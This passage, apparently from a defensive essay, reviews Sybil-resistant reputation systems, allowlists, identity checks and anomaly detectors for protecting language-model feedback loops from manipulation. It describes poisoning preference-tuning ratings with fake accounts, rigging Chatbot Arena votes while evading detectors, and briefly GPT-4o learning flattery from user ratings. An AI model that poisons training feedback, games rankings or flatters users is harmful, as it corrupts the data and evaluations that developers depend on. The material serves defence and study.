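An attacker can still build up influence and then use it to do harm, but must first improve Alice's recommendations by as much as they later want to spoil them. Each account can do net harm of at most its starting balance, c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), state this guarantee for any sequence of ratings, under what they call mild technical assumptions about the attack. It does not depend on how many raters are honest. A rater who wants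 to maximize their influence also does best by rating honestly.

### What honest newcomers pay

The limiter restricts an honest newcomer's influence as much as a fake account's, so it wastes some good information. Resnick and Sami proved that this waste is at most of order log(n/c) for each honest rater. They measure it as the extra error in Alice's predictions, summed over everything that person rated.

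The logarithm arises because a useful rater's balance grows like compound interest. Suppose each of someone's ratings would reduce the error by 0.1 at full strength, and by proportionally less at partial strength. Their balance grows by 10% with each rating that Alice later checks. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, it starts at 0.001 and reaches full strength after 73 ratings. With n = 1,000,000, it takes 145. Protecting against a thousand times as many fake accounts only doubles the number of ratings needed, because log 1,000,000 is twice log 1,000.

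That works well for people who rate a lot. Someone who rates 20 films and stops would have a balance of about seven millionths in the second case, so their ratings would have had almost no effect. Even if 1,000 newcomers made the same correct judgement about a film, together they would move the prediction only about 0.1% of the way towards it.

In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each honest rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. If a million fake accounts guess whether Alice will like each film by tossing a coin, about 1,000 of them will have perfect records after ten films, and about one after 20. Until then, a lucky guesser's record looks the same as that of a person with good judgement, so the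 system has to limit the influence of both. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, there will always be enough lucky guessers that a system has to discard everybody's ratings to keep the guarantee.

### Would the guarantee hold for a language model?

The proof requires an honest verdict on each prediction after the ratings have come in. Alice gives one by rating the film after watching it, and she has a reason to be honest because the recommendations are for her. A chatbot's developer usually has no one in Alice's position, because nobody else rates the same answer. The developer could use paid raters or automated tests to check a sample. But if it checked 1% of ratings, the useful rater in the earlier example would need about 7,300 ratings to reach full strength instead of 73.

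Checking ratings also takes time. In a loop as fast as Cursor's, an account could use the same balance on hundreds of ratings before the first check was finished. To prevent this, the developer would have to set aside part of the balance for each unchecked rating, which would slow honest users down further.

The larger obstacle is that the proof covers only immediate damage, meaning the change in the prediction for the film someone has just rated. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker who knows the algorithm might choose ratings that distort later predictions, but leave this problem for future work. The problem is more serious in preference tuning than in a film recommender. The user has already read the answer they are rating, so nearly all of the rating's effect is on the model's later answers to other people. To count that damage against an account, the developer would need to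 estimate how the model would have behaved without the account's ratings, on prompts that nobody has written yet.

The limiter also adds up errors as if they all mattered equally. Someone could build up a balance by rating recipes accurately, then use it to teach a coding model to skip a security check. Keeping a separate balance for each subject would make this harder, but honest users would then have to build up a new balance in every subject.

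A developer can still copy the design by giving new accounts little influence and raising it only when their ratings have been checked and found useful. This would probably make attacks slower and more expensive, but it would not limit the total damage to c, because preference tuning does not meet the assumptions behind that limit.

### Giving no credit for unneeded votes

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for sites where a user wants a few good items from a long list, such as the news-sharing site Digg. They argue against trial periods, in which a new account has to vote for, say, ten good stories before its votes count. An attacker can pass the trial by voting for ten popular stories, which helps nobody, and then cheat.

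For each reader, DSybil keeps a trust score for every voter, and new accounts start at zero. If the voters for a story have enough combined trust, DSybil can recommend it. If no story has enough, DSybil picks one at random. When a random pick turns out well, DSybil doubles the trust of the story's voters and shares a small fixed amount among those who had none. When any recommended story turns out badly, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it. When a story that already had enough trust turns out well, its voters gain nothing. Attackers therefore cannot gain trust by voting for stories that already have enough support, although honest voters sometimes miss out on trust they deserve.

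DSybil's expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order D · log M, where M is the largest number of fake accounts voting on any one story and D is the smallest number of like-minded honest voters who have together voted for a good share of the good stories. Raising M from a million to ten billion increases the bound by about 64%. Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of Digg data, in which stories averaged 1,239 honest voters. With up to ten billion fake voters per story, about 12% of its recommendations were bad, compared with 4% for a reader who had used DSybil for a month before the attack began.

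These results are consistent with Resnick and Sami's lower bound. The attacker can create unlimited accounts over time, but the number voting on each story must be finite, and the losses grow with the logarithm of that number. DSybil also has an easier task, because it only needs to find the reader one good story, not predict their opinion of every story.

It works because a few enthusiasts vote on many stories, so a reader can soon find someone reliable to follow. Chatbot users have no shared list of items to vote on.

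### A guarantee for every honest group

Honest people can disagree, and when they do, a single trust score tends to penalize the smaller group. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) offers a guarantee that covers all honest users. In its model, chance or an outside system proposes a meeting between two users, or between a user and something like a film or a restaurant. A protocol decides whether the meeting goes ahead, and anyone who takes part learns how much they gained or lost.

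Pick any group of users who follow the protocol, and compare their total gains with what they would have gained by meeting only each other, as if they had known from the start whom to trust. With N users and T proposed meetings, the group falls short by at most the order of

ρ · (N · T²)^(1/3)

where ρ is the largest possible gain or loss from one meeting. This holds for every such group at the same time. People who like formal answers and people who like casual ones could both do well, and the protocol would not have to decide which group was right.

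At the heart of the protocol is a table P, whose entry for users a and b is the probability of letting them meet. Every entry starts at 1, so newcomers begin with full trust. After each meeting, a learning algorithm chooses how strongly to join or cut each pair, and the table changes to

new P = (1 − J − C) · P + J

where J is the strength of the join and C the strength of the cut. If some honest group were doing much worse than it could, then joining its members to each other and cutting them off from outsiders would bring a clear improvement. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed pattern of joins and cuts, so it cannot keep missing an improvement of that size.

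The loss is larger than the Influence Limiter's. Each dishonest user can add a loss of order ρ · k^(2/3), where k is the number of proposed meetings per user. When k rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, this loss grows 100-fold, so the loss per meeting falls by nine-tenths. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss below the order of ρ · √k, because honest users have to lose that much to gather enough evidence against a dishonest user.

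The loss is per account, so a thousand fake accounts could do a thousand times the damage of one. Christiano assumes verifiable identities, so his protocol needs the Sybil problem to be solved first. He also notes that honest users might do better by departing from the protocol, and that it cannot pick the best of a hundred similar merchants because it only approves or blocks meetings that something else has proposed.

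The protocol's main attraction is that it can serve groups with opposite tastes by sending them to different restaurants. That is also the hardest feature to carry over to a language model, because a developer who trains one model on everyone's ratings has to give both groups the same parameters. The guarantee could hold only if the model gave different people different answers, and users would still need to find out whether each answer had helped them.

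### Spreading trust from known accounts

Trust can also spread from a few accounts that the developer already knows. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), designed such a method for file-sharing networks, where members download files from each other and some files are fakes. Each member scores the others by the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each member's scores add up to 1. It then repeatedly updates everyone's trust:

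tᵢ = (1 − a) · Σⱼ cⱼᵢ · tⱼ + a · pᵢ

Here tᵢ is member i's trust, and cⱼᵢ is the scaled score that member j gives to member i. The designers assign some trust in advance, and pᵢ is member i's share of it, which is zero for most members. The constant a is between 0 and 1. A member earns trust when trusted members have had good experiences with them.

The accounts trusted in advance limit how much a gang can boost itself. Suppose honest members mistakenly give 1% of their trust to a gang whose members trust only each other. Without the last term (a = 0), trust leaks into the gang and never comes out, so the gang eventually holds all of it. With a = 0.1, the gang ends up with about 8%. Adding fake accounts raises this share only if they win more trust from outside the gang.

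Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations. When 40% of members belonged to a gang that always supplied fakes, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes, such as sharing a fake they had downloaded and not deleted. But when gang members supplied real files half the time, fakes rose to 28% of downloads.

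The attackers did even better when they divided the work. Some gang members supplied only real files and passed the trust they earned to partners who supplied only fakes. These gangs got about 5,000 fake files downloaded by supplying 400 real ones, while gangs whose members all mixed real and fake files had to supply more than 1,000 real ones. A developer who checked only the well-behaved accounts' files would find nothing wrong.

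Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses:

- If the designers trust a gang member in advance, the method loses much of its protection.
- The system sends 10% of requests to members with no trust so that newcomers can prove themselves. An attacker can flood this pool with fake accounts, which both spreads fakes and crowds out honest newcomers.
- A member who sends a virus once in every 100 downloads keeps an excellent reputation.

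Other methods try to contain fake accounts by using the friendships between users, on the assumption that an attacker can create accounts easily but finds it hard to befriend honest people. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu report in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that such methods typically miss a simple Sybil attack already found on real sites. Yu and colleagues add that a few compromised users may be enough to defeat these methods. If everyone has ten friends and the attacker takes over 0.1% of honest accounts, the number of friendships those accounts have equals 1% of the number of honest users. Even a very good defence might admit one fake voter for each of those friendships, so the fake votes would equal the honest votes if 1% of honest users voted.

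Chatbot users don't normally rate or befriend each other, so a developer would have to build the links some other way. It could trust a user more when the user's verdicts match those of hired raters on the same answers, then extend some of that trust to others who agree with the user. Two people can be linked only if they have judged the same answer, so some answers would have to go to several people. The developer would also have to choose whom to trust at the start. Prost cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation system can resist Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats all accounts alike and looks only at the links between them.

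## Do allowlists and identity checks solve the problem?

A reputation system that treats all accounts alike cannot resist fake ones, so a developer has to treat some accounts differently from the start. The simplest way is an allowlist, which gives everyone who is not on it a source weight of zero. The rule for approval can be strict or loose:

| Who can influence training | What the rule prevents | What it lets through |
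|---|---|---|
| Vetted experts only | Nearly all fake accounts and most careless feedback | Experts' own mistakes, conflicts of interest, bribed or hacked experts |
| Paying or verified accounts | Very cheap mass registration | Bought, rented and stolen accounts |
| Accounts past an age and activity threshold | Throwaway accounts | Patient attackers and old accounts bought from others |
| Everyone | Nothing | Everything |

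A strict allowlist discards a lot of feedback and makes each listed source more valuable to an attacker. If 100 experts count equally, someone who bribes or hacks one of them controls 1% of the influence, compared with 0.0001% for one account among a million. Vetting experts, like vetting hired raters, shows only that they were competent when the developer tested them. A developer can use experts less restrictively by checking everyone else's feedback against theirs.

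### Wikipedia's thresholds

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but administrators can "protect" those that attract vandalism or disputes. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) describes the main levels. Semi-protection limits editing to "confirmed" editors, whose accounts are at least four days old and have made ten edits. A stricter level requires "extended confirmed" status, which takes 30 days and 500 edits. Under "pending changes", anyone can edit, but a reviewer must approve newcomers' changes before most readers see them. At any time administrators protect less than 1% of pages, but protected articles received about 15% of all views in 2022.

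Age and activity requirements affect a large-scale attacker differently. A thousand accounts can all age at once, so waiting 30 days with a thousand takes little more effort than waiting with one. Making 500 edits with each would take 500,000 in total, though software could make many of them if trivial changes count. Wikipedia's *Extended confirmed definition* (2025) records a proposal to lengthen the wait from 30 days to 90. The change would delay a patient attacker once, by two months, and would equally delay every honest newcomer who edits a lot.

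People try to get around Wikipedia's stricter rule, which applies to all articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* reports that the site's Arbitration Committee banned one editor partly for encouraging others to game the rule. The committee has also let administrators restrict people who edit too much on this subject. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that these editors must make at least two-thirds of their edits on other subjects, even if they have broken no other rule. A similar rule for live feedback would force someone who wanted to give 100 dishonest ratings on one subject to give 200 on others, which would triple the work but not prevent the attack.

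A long record of contributions doesn't guarantee that a user is trustworthy either. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a significant step, expert says* reports a ban on an editor with more than 64,000 edits, 128 times the threshold. JNS takes a side in the dispute, so its account of the editor's conduct needs caution. But a researcher it quotes points out that banning someone does not remove what they have already contributed, and this applies to any allowlist. Wikipedia keeps a record of every edit, so others can find and undo them, but a developer would have much more trouble finding how one user's ratings changed a model.

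### What the thresholds cost

The clearest evidence on restricting newcomers comes from wikis hosted by the company Wikia. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) compares more than 130 of them just before and just after they began requiring accounts to edit. In a typical wiki, the number of edits that other users reverted fell from 44 to 10 a week (77%). But edits that nobody reverted also fell, from 617 to 409 a week (34%), so the wiki lost about six of these for every reverted edit it avoided.

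Editors who had registered before the change also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, possibly because unregistered visitors' contributions prompt regulars to respond. Excluding some users from live feedback could similarly reduce what the remaining ones contribute, though the effect would probably be weaker because chatbot users don't see each other's ratings.

The wikis chose this change and the study has no control group, so other wikis might see different results. But the fall in good edits persisted in every alternative analysis the researchers tried. An apparent 22% rise in new accounts was much less reliable and disappeared when they left out the largest wikis.

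Requiring an account is a mild restriction, and semi-protection is slightly stricter. Ruprechter and colleagues studied its effects by matching 24,154 articles that administrators protected with similar articles for which they had refused protection. They scored quality with software that measures features such as references and headings, not accuracy. Overall, the differences were tiny. Twelve weeks later, articles protected for a week or more scored about 2% of a standard deviation higher.

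The effect of protection depended on an article's initial quality. Weak articles scored about 0.04 standard deviations lower just after a week-long protection began, while good ones scored about 0.06 higher by week 12, though that gain was not statistically significant. This may be because good articles tended to deteriorate if administrators left them open, whereas weak ones tended to improve. By analogy, a developer might restrict feedback on subjects the model already handles well and accept more on subjects it handles poorly, although the developer will also find it hardest to recognize false feedback there.

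Restrictions can also stop newcomers from becoming regulars. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) cites studies in which quality controls slowed the growth of online communities, because new users are sensitive to how others receive their well-meant but often poor early efforts. A chatbot's operator could avoid some of this by accepting newcomers' ratings but not training on them until the accounts qualify.

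Losing six good edits for each bad one blocked is worthwhile only if the bad ones do enough damage. A wiki can undo vandalism in seconds, but poisoned ratings can teach a model a falsehood that the usual tests miss. A developer therefore has more reason than a wiki to accept the loss, if the restriction would stop those ratings.

### Europe's trusted flaggers

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone can report illegal content to an online platform, but Article 22 requires platforms to deal first with reports from organizations approved as "trusted flaggers". According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, these organizations must have expertise in detecting illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. National regulators award the status and can withdraw it, and flaggers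 must publish annual reports. By November 6, 2026, regulators had approved 90 organizations in 22 countries, including child protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*).

Two features would suit a system for weighting feedback. An organization gets priority only within its area of expertise, so a copyright group gets none for its reports of hate speech, and the platform still decides whether each report is right. A developer could likewise move an expert's correction to the front of a review queue without automatically training on it.

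Before the DSA, platforms chose trusted flaggers by their own criteria. A study the Commission published in May 2026 found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, and these often selected flaggers by reputation (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Formal criteria are easier to contest but still leave room for judgement. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, summarize earlier work by legal scholars, including Jacob van de Kerkhof, who question how regulators can assess "objectivity" and warn that platforms may remove too much content.

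Sekwenz and colleagues also interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organization had spent more than 200 hours on its application. The status brought no extra money, and several organizations fitted the work around other duties. Platforms sometimes slowed them down. One accepted only ten web addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour. The researchers conclude that only some causes will gain trusted flaggers, because applying takes skill and time. An expert allowlist for AI feedback would probably favour well-resourced groups in the same way.

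Other experiences suggest that official trusted status does not ensure that platforms act on a report quickly, or at all. In heise online's *Digital Services Act*, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations said that Facebook took seven days to act on a report about a fraudulent seller, and that none of its three reports to AliExpress in 2025 led to a deletion. Because these complaints and the interviews come from flaggers, they are good evidence about the burden of the work but cannot establish how accurate the reports were. The Commission expects trusted flaggers to be more accurate than ordinary users, which is plausible, especially on clear matters such as counterfeit goods. One interviewee reported a very high success rate with intellectual property but expected political content to be harder.

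A trusted organization may also have an interest in the outcome. The Commission's draft guidelines let regulators examine commercial applicants' accuracy more closely, according to a response from eco (2026), a German internet industry association. The guidelines also recommend that authorities with the power to order removals should not be trusted flaggers, since platforms might treat their reports as orders. In October 2026 the Commission nevertheless proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek trusted flagger status and also be able to ask national authorities for removal orders. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organizations want the Commission to withdraw the plan. An AI developer would create a similar conflict of interest if it let a software company's engineers judge answers that compare the company's products with a rival's.

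### The price of a thousand accounts

Most services will ask users for something meant to be scarce, such as a phone number, rather than vet each person. Vendors sell a way past this check by receiving the text message that confirms a new account, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

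According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a text-message verification was $0.10 for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A thousand verifications would cost about $100 on X and $1,020 on WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If an attacker had to pay for every attempt and only 21% worked, a thousand X accounts would still cost about $480. These prices don't include the cost of running the accounts afterwards.

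Stricter rules on SIM cards raise the price of phone verification. Across platforms, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the higher prices in Japan and Australia to the price of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. But if a service accepts numbers from every country, attackers can buy the cheapest ones.

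A subscription is a stronger barrier, but only if the developer also limits what one account can do. Suppose an attack needs R ratings, the developer counts at most m from each account, and an account costs c. The attack then costs roughly

c · R / m

If R = 200 and there is no effective limit on ratings per account, an attacker needs only one $20 subscription. If only one rating per account counts, the attacker needs 200 subscriptions, which cost $4,000. If accounts require a $0.10 phone check instead of a subscription, the same limit makes the attack cost $20. Even $4,000 would not deter a company that expects to profit from a chatbot's recommendations.

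Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed stricter checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found sites advertising TikTok accounts with verified real names and "high trust" Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. The advertisements do not prove that the accounts work, but they show that sellers try to charge for trust. Accounts with better standing are worth more to attackers, so an age threshold may create a market for old accounts.

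### One credential per person

A proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their identity, and prevents websites from linking the person's activity across services. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a credential of this kind after scanning a person's irises.

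This would greatly weaken Sybil attacks. The attacker who used 300 accounts to outvote 200 honest people about a bank would have one vote in 201. Banned users would also find it harder to return, because they could not start again under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick suggested such free but unreplaceable pseudonyms in 2001.

The limit holds only if people keep their credentials to themselves. Someone could sell access to theirs or let software use it, and the credential would still pass the website's check. If issuers don't compare records, one person may be able to get a credential from each. A strict requirement would also exclude people who can't get a credential or who object to an iris scan.

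Even a perfect credential provides no evidence of honesty or competence. One real person can give 200 dishonest ratings, and a company can ask 300 real employees to upvote its products. An identity check also wouldn't have stopped users from rewarding flattery in GPT-4o, since that needed no fake accounts. Proof of personhood lets a developer reliably count or limit feedback per person, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each person's judgement.

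### Privacy settings as an accidental allowlist

Developers also exclude many users for reasons unrelated to trust. In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept business customers' conversations out of training by default. OpenAI trained on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opted out. Anthropic had begun asking individual Claude users to choose whether to allow training on theirs, and Google let Gemini app users turn off the setting that allowed it to use their chats. These settings protect privacy and trade secrets, but they give many people's implicit feedback a source weight of zero.

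Explicit feedback could come from a different group of users than implicit feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they might train on a conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if that user had opted out of training. A developer might therefore learn from an opted-out user's thumbs-down but not from the same person rewording a question in an unrated conversation.

The people left in the pool are unlikely to be a random sample. Professionals who use a chatbot through their employer are mostly missing, and users who opt out may know or care more about privacy, but attackers have good reason to leave training on.

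Suppose 1,000 honest users could recognize a missing security check in a program, and an attacker has 100 accounts that praise the unsafe version. If everyone's feedback counted, the attacker would control about 9% of the accounts giving feedback on the program. If 800 of the honest users have business accounts, whose feedback isn't used, and half of the rest opt out, only 100 remain, and the attacker's share rises to 50%. A developer could partly replace the missing feedback by paying security experts to judge such programs, or by asking business customers to volunteer feedback on them.

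## Can unusual behaviour reveal manipulation?

An attacker who gets past an identity check still has to give feedback, and unusual patterns in that feedback may expose the attack. Researchers have studied this kind of anomaly detection longest in recommender systems, where sellers can profit by getting their products recommended.

### Shilling attacks

In a shilling attack, someone creates fake profiles that rate ordinary items plausibly and give a target item the highest possible score. Many recommenders predict what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes, so a fake profile has to look similar to real users before its rating of the target affects their recommendations.

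Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested such attacks on ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the website MovieLens, building on earlier experiments by O'Mahony and colleagues. In the most successful attack, 100 fake profiles gave 22 target films five stars and gave every other film a random score close to its average. This raised the number of target films in an average user's top 40 recommendations from about 0.6 to about 11. Yet none of their attacks raised the system's average error by more than 0.023 on a five-point scale so, as with the poisoned language models, a narrow attack barely changed a general measure of accuracy.

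The fake profiles made up 1.3% of users, but they supplied about a quarter of all ratings because each one rated every film. Real users rated 134 films on average, so an operator could easily have spotted the fakes, as Lam and Riedl acknowledge. An attacker could hide better by rating fewer films, but earlier research found that this can weaken the attack.

The nineteen-fold increase came from a recommender that looks for similar users. With one that looks for similar films, even the strongest attack left less than one target film in the average top 40. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote in the user-based recommender, so Lam and Riedl suggest getting early ratings of new films from a trusted source, such as professional critics. An AI developer could likewise get trusted ratings for subjects that few users rate.

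### Finding profiles built from one recipe

A detector trained on labelled examples of past attacks will miss attacks that nobody labelled (Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*). *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) presents methods that need no labels, and *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) extends them. One of these methods uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences between people's ratings.

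Real people's tastes follow patterns, so someone who loves one horror film will probably like others. Fake profiles built the same way from average scores and random noise have no tastes, so they resemble each other more than real people's profiles do.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the main pattern separates fans of horror from fans of romance. Take two horror films and two romances, and subtract each film's average score from a user's ratings. If h₁ and h₂ are the results for the horror films and r₁ and r₂ are those for the romances, the strength of the user's taste is

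(h₁ + h₂ − r₁ − r₂)²

A horror fan who rates the horror films one star above average and the romances one star below scores 4² = 16, as does a romance fan with the opposite ratings. A fake profile with random deviations of +1, −1, +1 and −1 scores 0. An honest person could easily get a low score on four films, but over hundreds of films the fakes should stand out as a group with almost no preference for either genre.

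Mehta reports high accuracy and says earlier detectors had low precision, meaning many of the profiles they flagged were honest. But PCA works only if the attacker creates fakes with a method that ignores real tastes. A fake that copied the horror fan's ratings and added five stars for the target would also score 16. If every fake copied a different person, the fakes would no longer be unusually alike. Researchers were already studying disguised attacks in 2006, according to the bibliography of *Shilling attacks against recommender systems* (2014), a survey by Gunes, Kaleli and colleagues.

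### Accounts that act in step

The purpose of fake accounts is harder to disguise. A customer who buys 1,000 "likes" for a Facebook page wants them on that page, often by a deadline. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Facebook used this to find groups of accounts acting together. The method looks for groups of at least n users who liked the same m pages, with the group's likes for each page falling within a short period. The periods can be at different times for different pages, so an attacker can't avoid detection by pausing between customers. A looser version also catches users who match the group on only most of the pages.

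Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 users, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers. The attacker can safely use every account on the first four pages, but can use at most 19 accounts on each remaining page in any week. That gives 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes in the first week, instead of 100,000. A better arrangement might produce more, but finding the best one is related to a mathematical problem from 1951 that was still unsolved in 2013.

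Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch flagged in February 2013 and found that all 22 had used deceit to produce likes. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one in eight flagged groups were innocent, a random sample of 22 would include no innocent groups about 5% of the time.

Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced the likes in 13 groups, and the other four involved stolen passwords, other malware or trickery. Most of the groups used real people's accounts, probably without the owners' knowledge. Facebook removed some of the likes that the users it caught had made in the past month and stopped them from liking pages for the next month, but it did not ban them.

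*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to other actions, such as uploading photos and following people. Its system, SynchroTrap, counts two actions as a match if they share a target or an internet address and happen at about the same time, for example within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by their total number of actions, with each matched pair counted once. If each account uploads ten photos and eight of the uploads match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap groups similar accounts and flags groups above a certain size.

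In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts as malicious and found 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample of the flagged accounts and judged over 99% of them malicious. A 1% error rate would still mean about 20,000 innocent accounts were flagged, and the check could not measure how many attackers SynchroTrap missed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can avoid detection by spreading out their actions, although this slows them down.

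These methods would be harder to use on chatbot feedback, because the developer would have to decide when ratings of different answers have the same target, perhaps by grouping conversations by subject. Feedback poisoning may also need too few accounts to be detected. If the detector only flags groups of at least 20 accounts, it would miss 19 accounts acting in unison. If each gave 11 ratings, they would supply 209, slightly more than the 200 used in several of the attacks by Hillel and colleagues.

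### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

A detector can be right about nearly every user and still be wrong about most of the users it flags, because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 5,000 are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags 2% of the honest users. It flags 4,500 attackers and 19,900 honest users, so only about 18% of the users it flags are attackers.

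In general, if b is the share of users who are attackers, d is the share of attackers that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest users that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

d · b / [d · b + f · (1 − b)]

For a rare attack, reducing f helps much more than raising d. Catching every attacker in the example would raise the figure only from 18% to 20%. Reducing the false positives has a much larger effect:

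| Honest users wrongly flagged | Number of honest users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,900 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4,975 | 47% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90% |

A developer could try to reach the last row by requiring two warning signs. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 4,050 attackers and 398 honest people, so 91% of the accounts flagged twice would be attackers. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both detectors may flag someone who works nights and writes in a rare language. SynchroTrap gathers better evidence by requiring accounts to match repeatedly and in large groups, which honest people's accounts seldom do by chance.

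### Banning, reducing weight and checking

Giving all 24,400 flagged accounts a source weight of zero would remove nine-tenths of the attackers and 2% of the honest users. The flagged group contains 4.4 honest users for every attacker, so this is worthwhile if an average attacker does more than 4.4 times as much harm as an average honest user does good. That is plausible for feedback poisoning, but less so for accounts that only spam the thumbs-up button. Because the honest users in the group behave unusually, they may also do more good than average, for example by reporting problems that nobody else has noticed.

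Reducing flagged users' weight is a compromise. With a weight of 0.1, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many ratings for the same effect, while honest users keep a little influence, much as newcomers do under the Influence Limiter. The reduction has to be large. Weighting flagged users by their chance of being honest, which is 82%, would leave attackers with 82% of their influence. Attackers also learn less about the detector from a silent reduction than from a ban, but honest users won't know they have anything to appeal.

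Checking every flagged account is fairer but slow. At five minutes each, 24,400 accounts would take about 2,030 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Reviewing groups is faster because one investigation can settle the status of many accounts. SynchroTrap's results for one month involved two million accounts but only 1,156 large campaigns. An AI developer could also leave suspicious ratings out of training until someone has checked a sample, then include them in a later update if they seem honest. The delay would do more harm in a loop like Cursor's, which depends on fresh data.

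### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models, asks which answer is better, and ranks the models by these votes. A high rank is valuable publicity. Hiding the names should stop people from voting for a favourite, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word counts could identify most of the models tested with over 95% accuracy. In simulations based on past votes, moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes. An attacker would have to send at least 10,000 prompts to cast them, because each model appears only occasionally.

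The researchers tested a detector that calculates how probable a user's votes would be for someone with ordinary preferences. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users have a voting record that improbable. It will therefore flag about 1% of ordinary users, so the base-rate problem applies here too. The true figure could be higher because the test assumes that honest users share the same preferences, but a poet and a programmer may reasonably prefer different models.

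The detector caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those cases. To catch them, the researchers proposed publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking. Attackers who copied it would also copy its errors, which would give them away. More noise made them easier to catch but gave everyone else a less accurate ranking.

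Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote reduced the simplest attack's gain by 80%. The test for improbable votes also worked against one version of the new attack until the researchers made about 20% of its votes normal. In this simulation, detection then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

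Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for a model when existing scores made it a clear underdog. Their attacks still raised the target by six or seven places under the strictest setting, which discarded a vote if the other model had more than a 70% chance of winning. This setting would also discard honest votes. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the filter would remove the quarter of honest votes that favour the weaker model, and the stronger one would appear to win every time.

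Making each vote expensive may be more effective. If the site ignored votes on prompts that someone had already used, attackers would have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at an estimated cost of $2.20. Sending 10,000 prompts would then cost $22,000, compared with about $440 for an attack on a site with no defences. But a company could avoid this cost by hiding an identifying mark in its own model's answers.

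Both 2025 studies simulated their attacks, and Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. But in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), researchers got an automated vote past the automated checks on its live site.

### When users press "Not Interested" together

Real users can also manipulate a system by coordinating. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) proposed a recommender that limits how much unwanted content people see. It predicts how likely each user is to mark a video "Not Interested" and removes videos whose risk is above a cutoff, which is the same for everyone. It uses past feedback to find how strict the cutoff must be to keep the average share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit.

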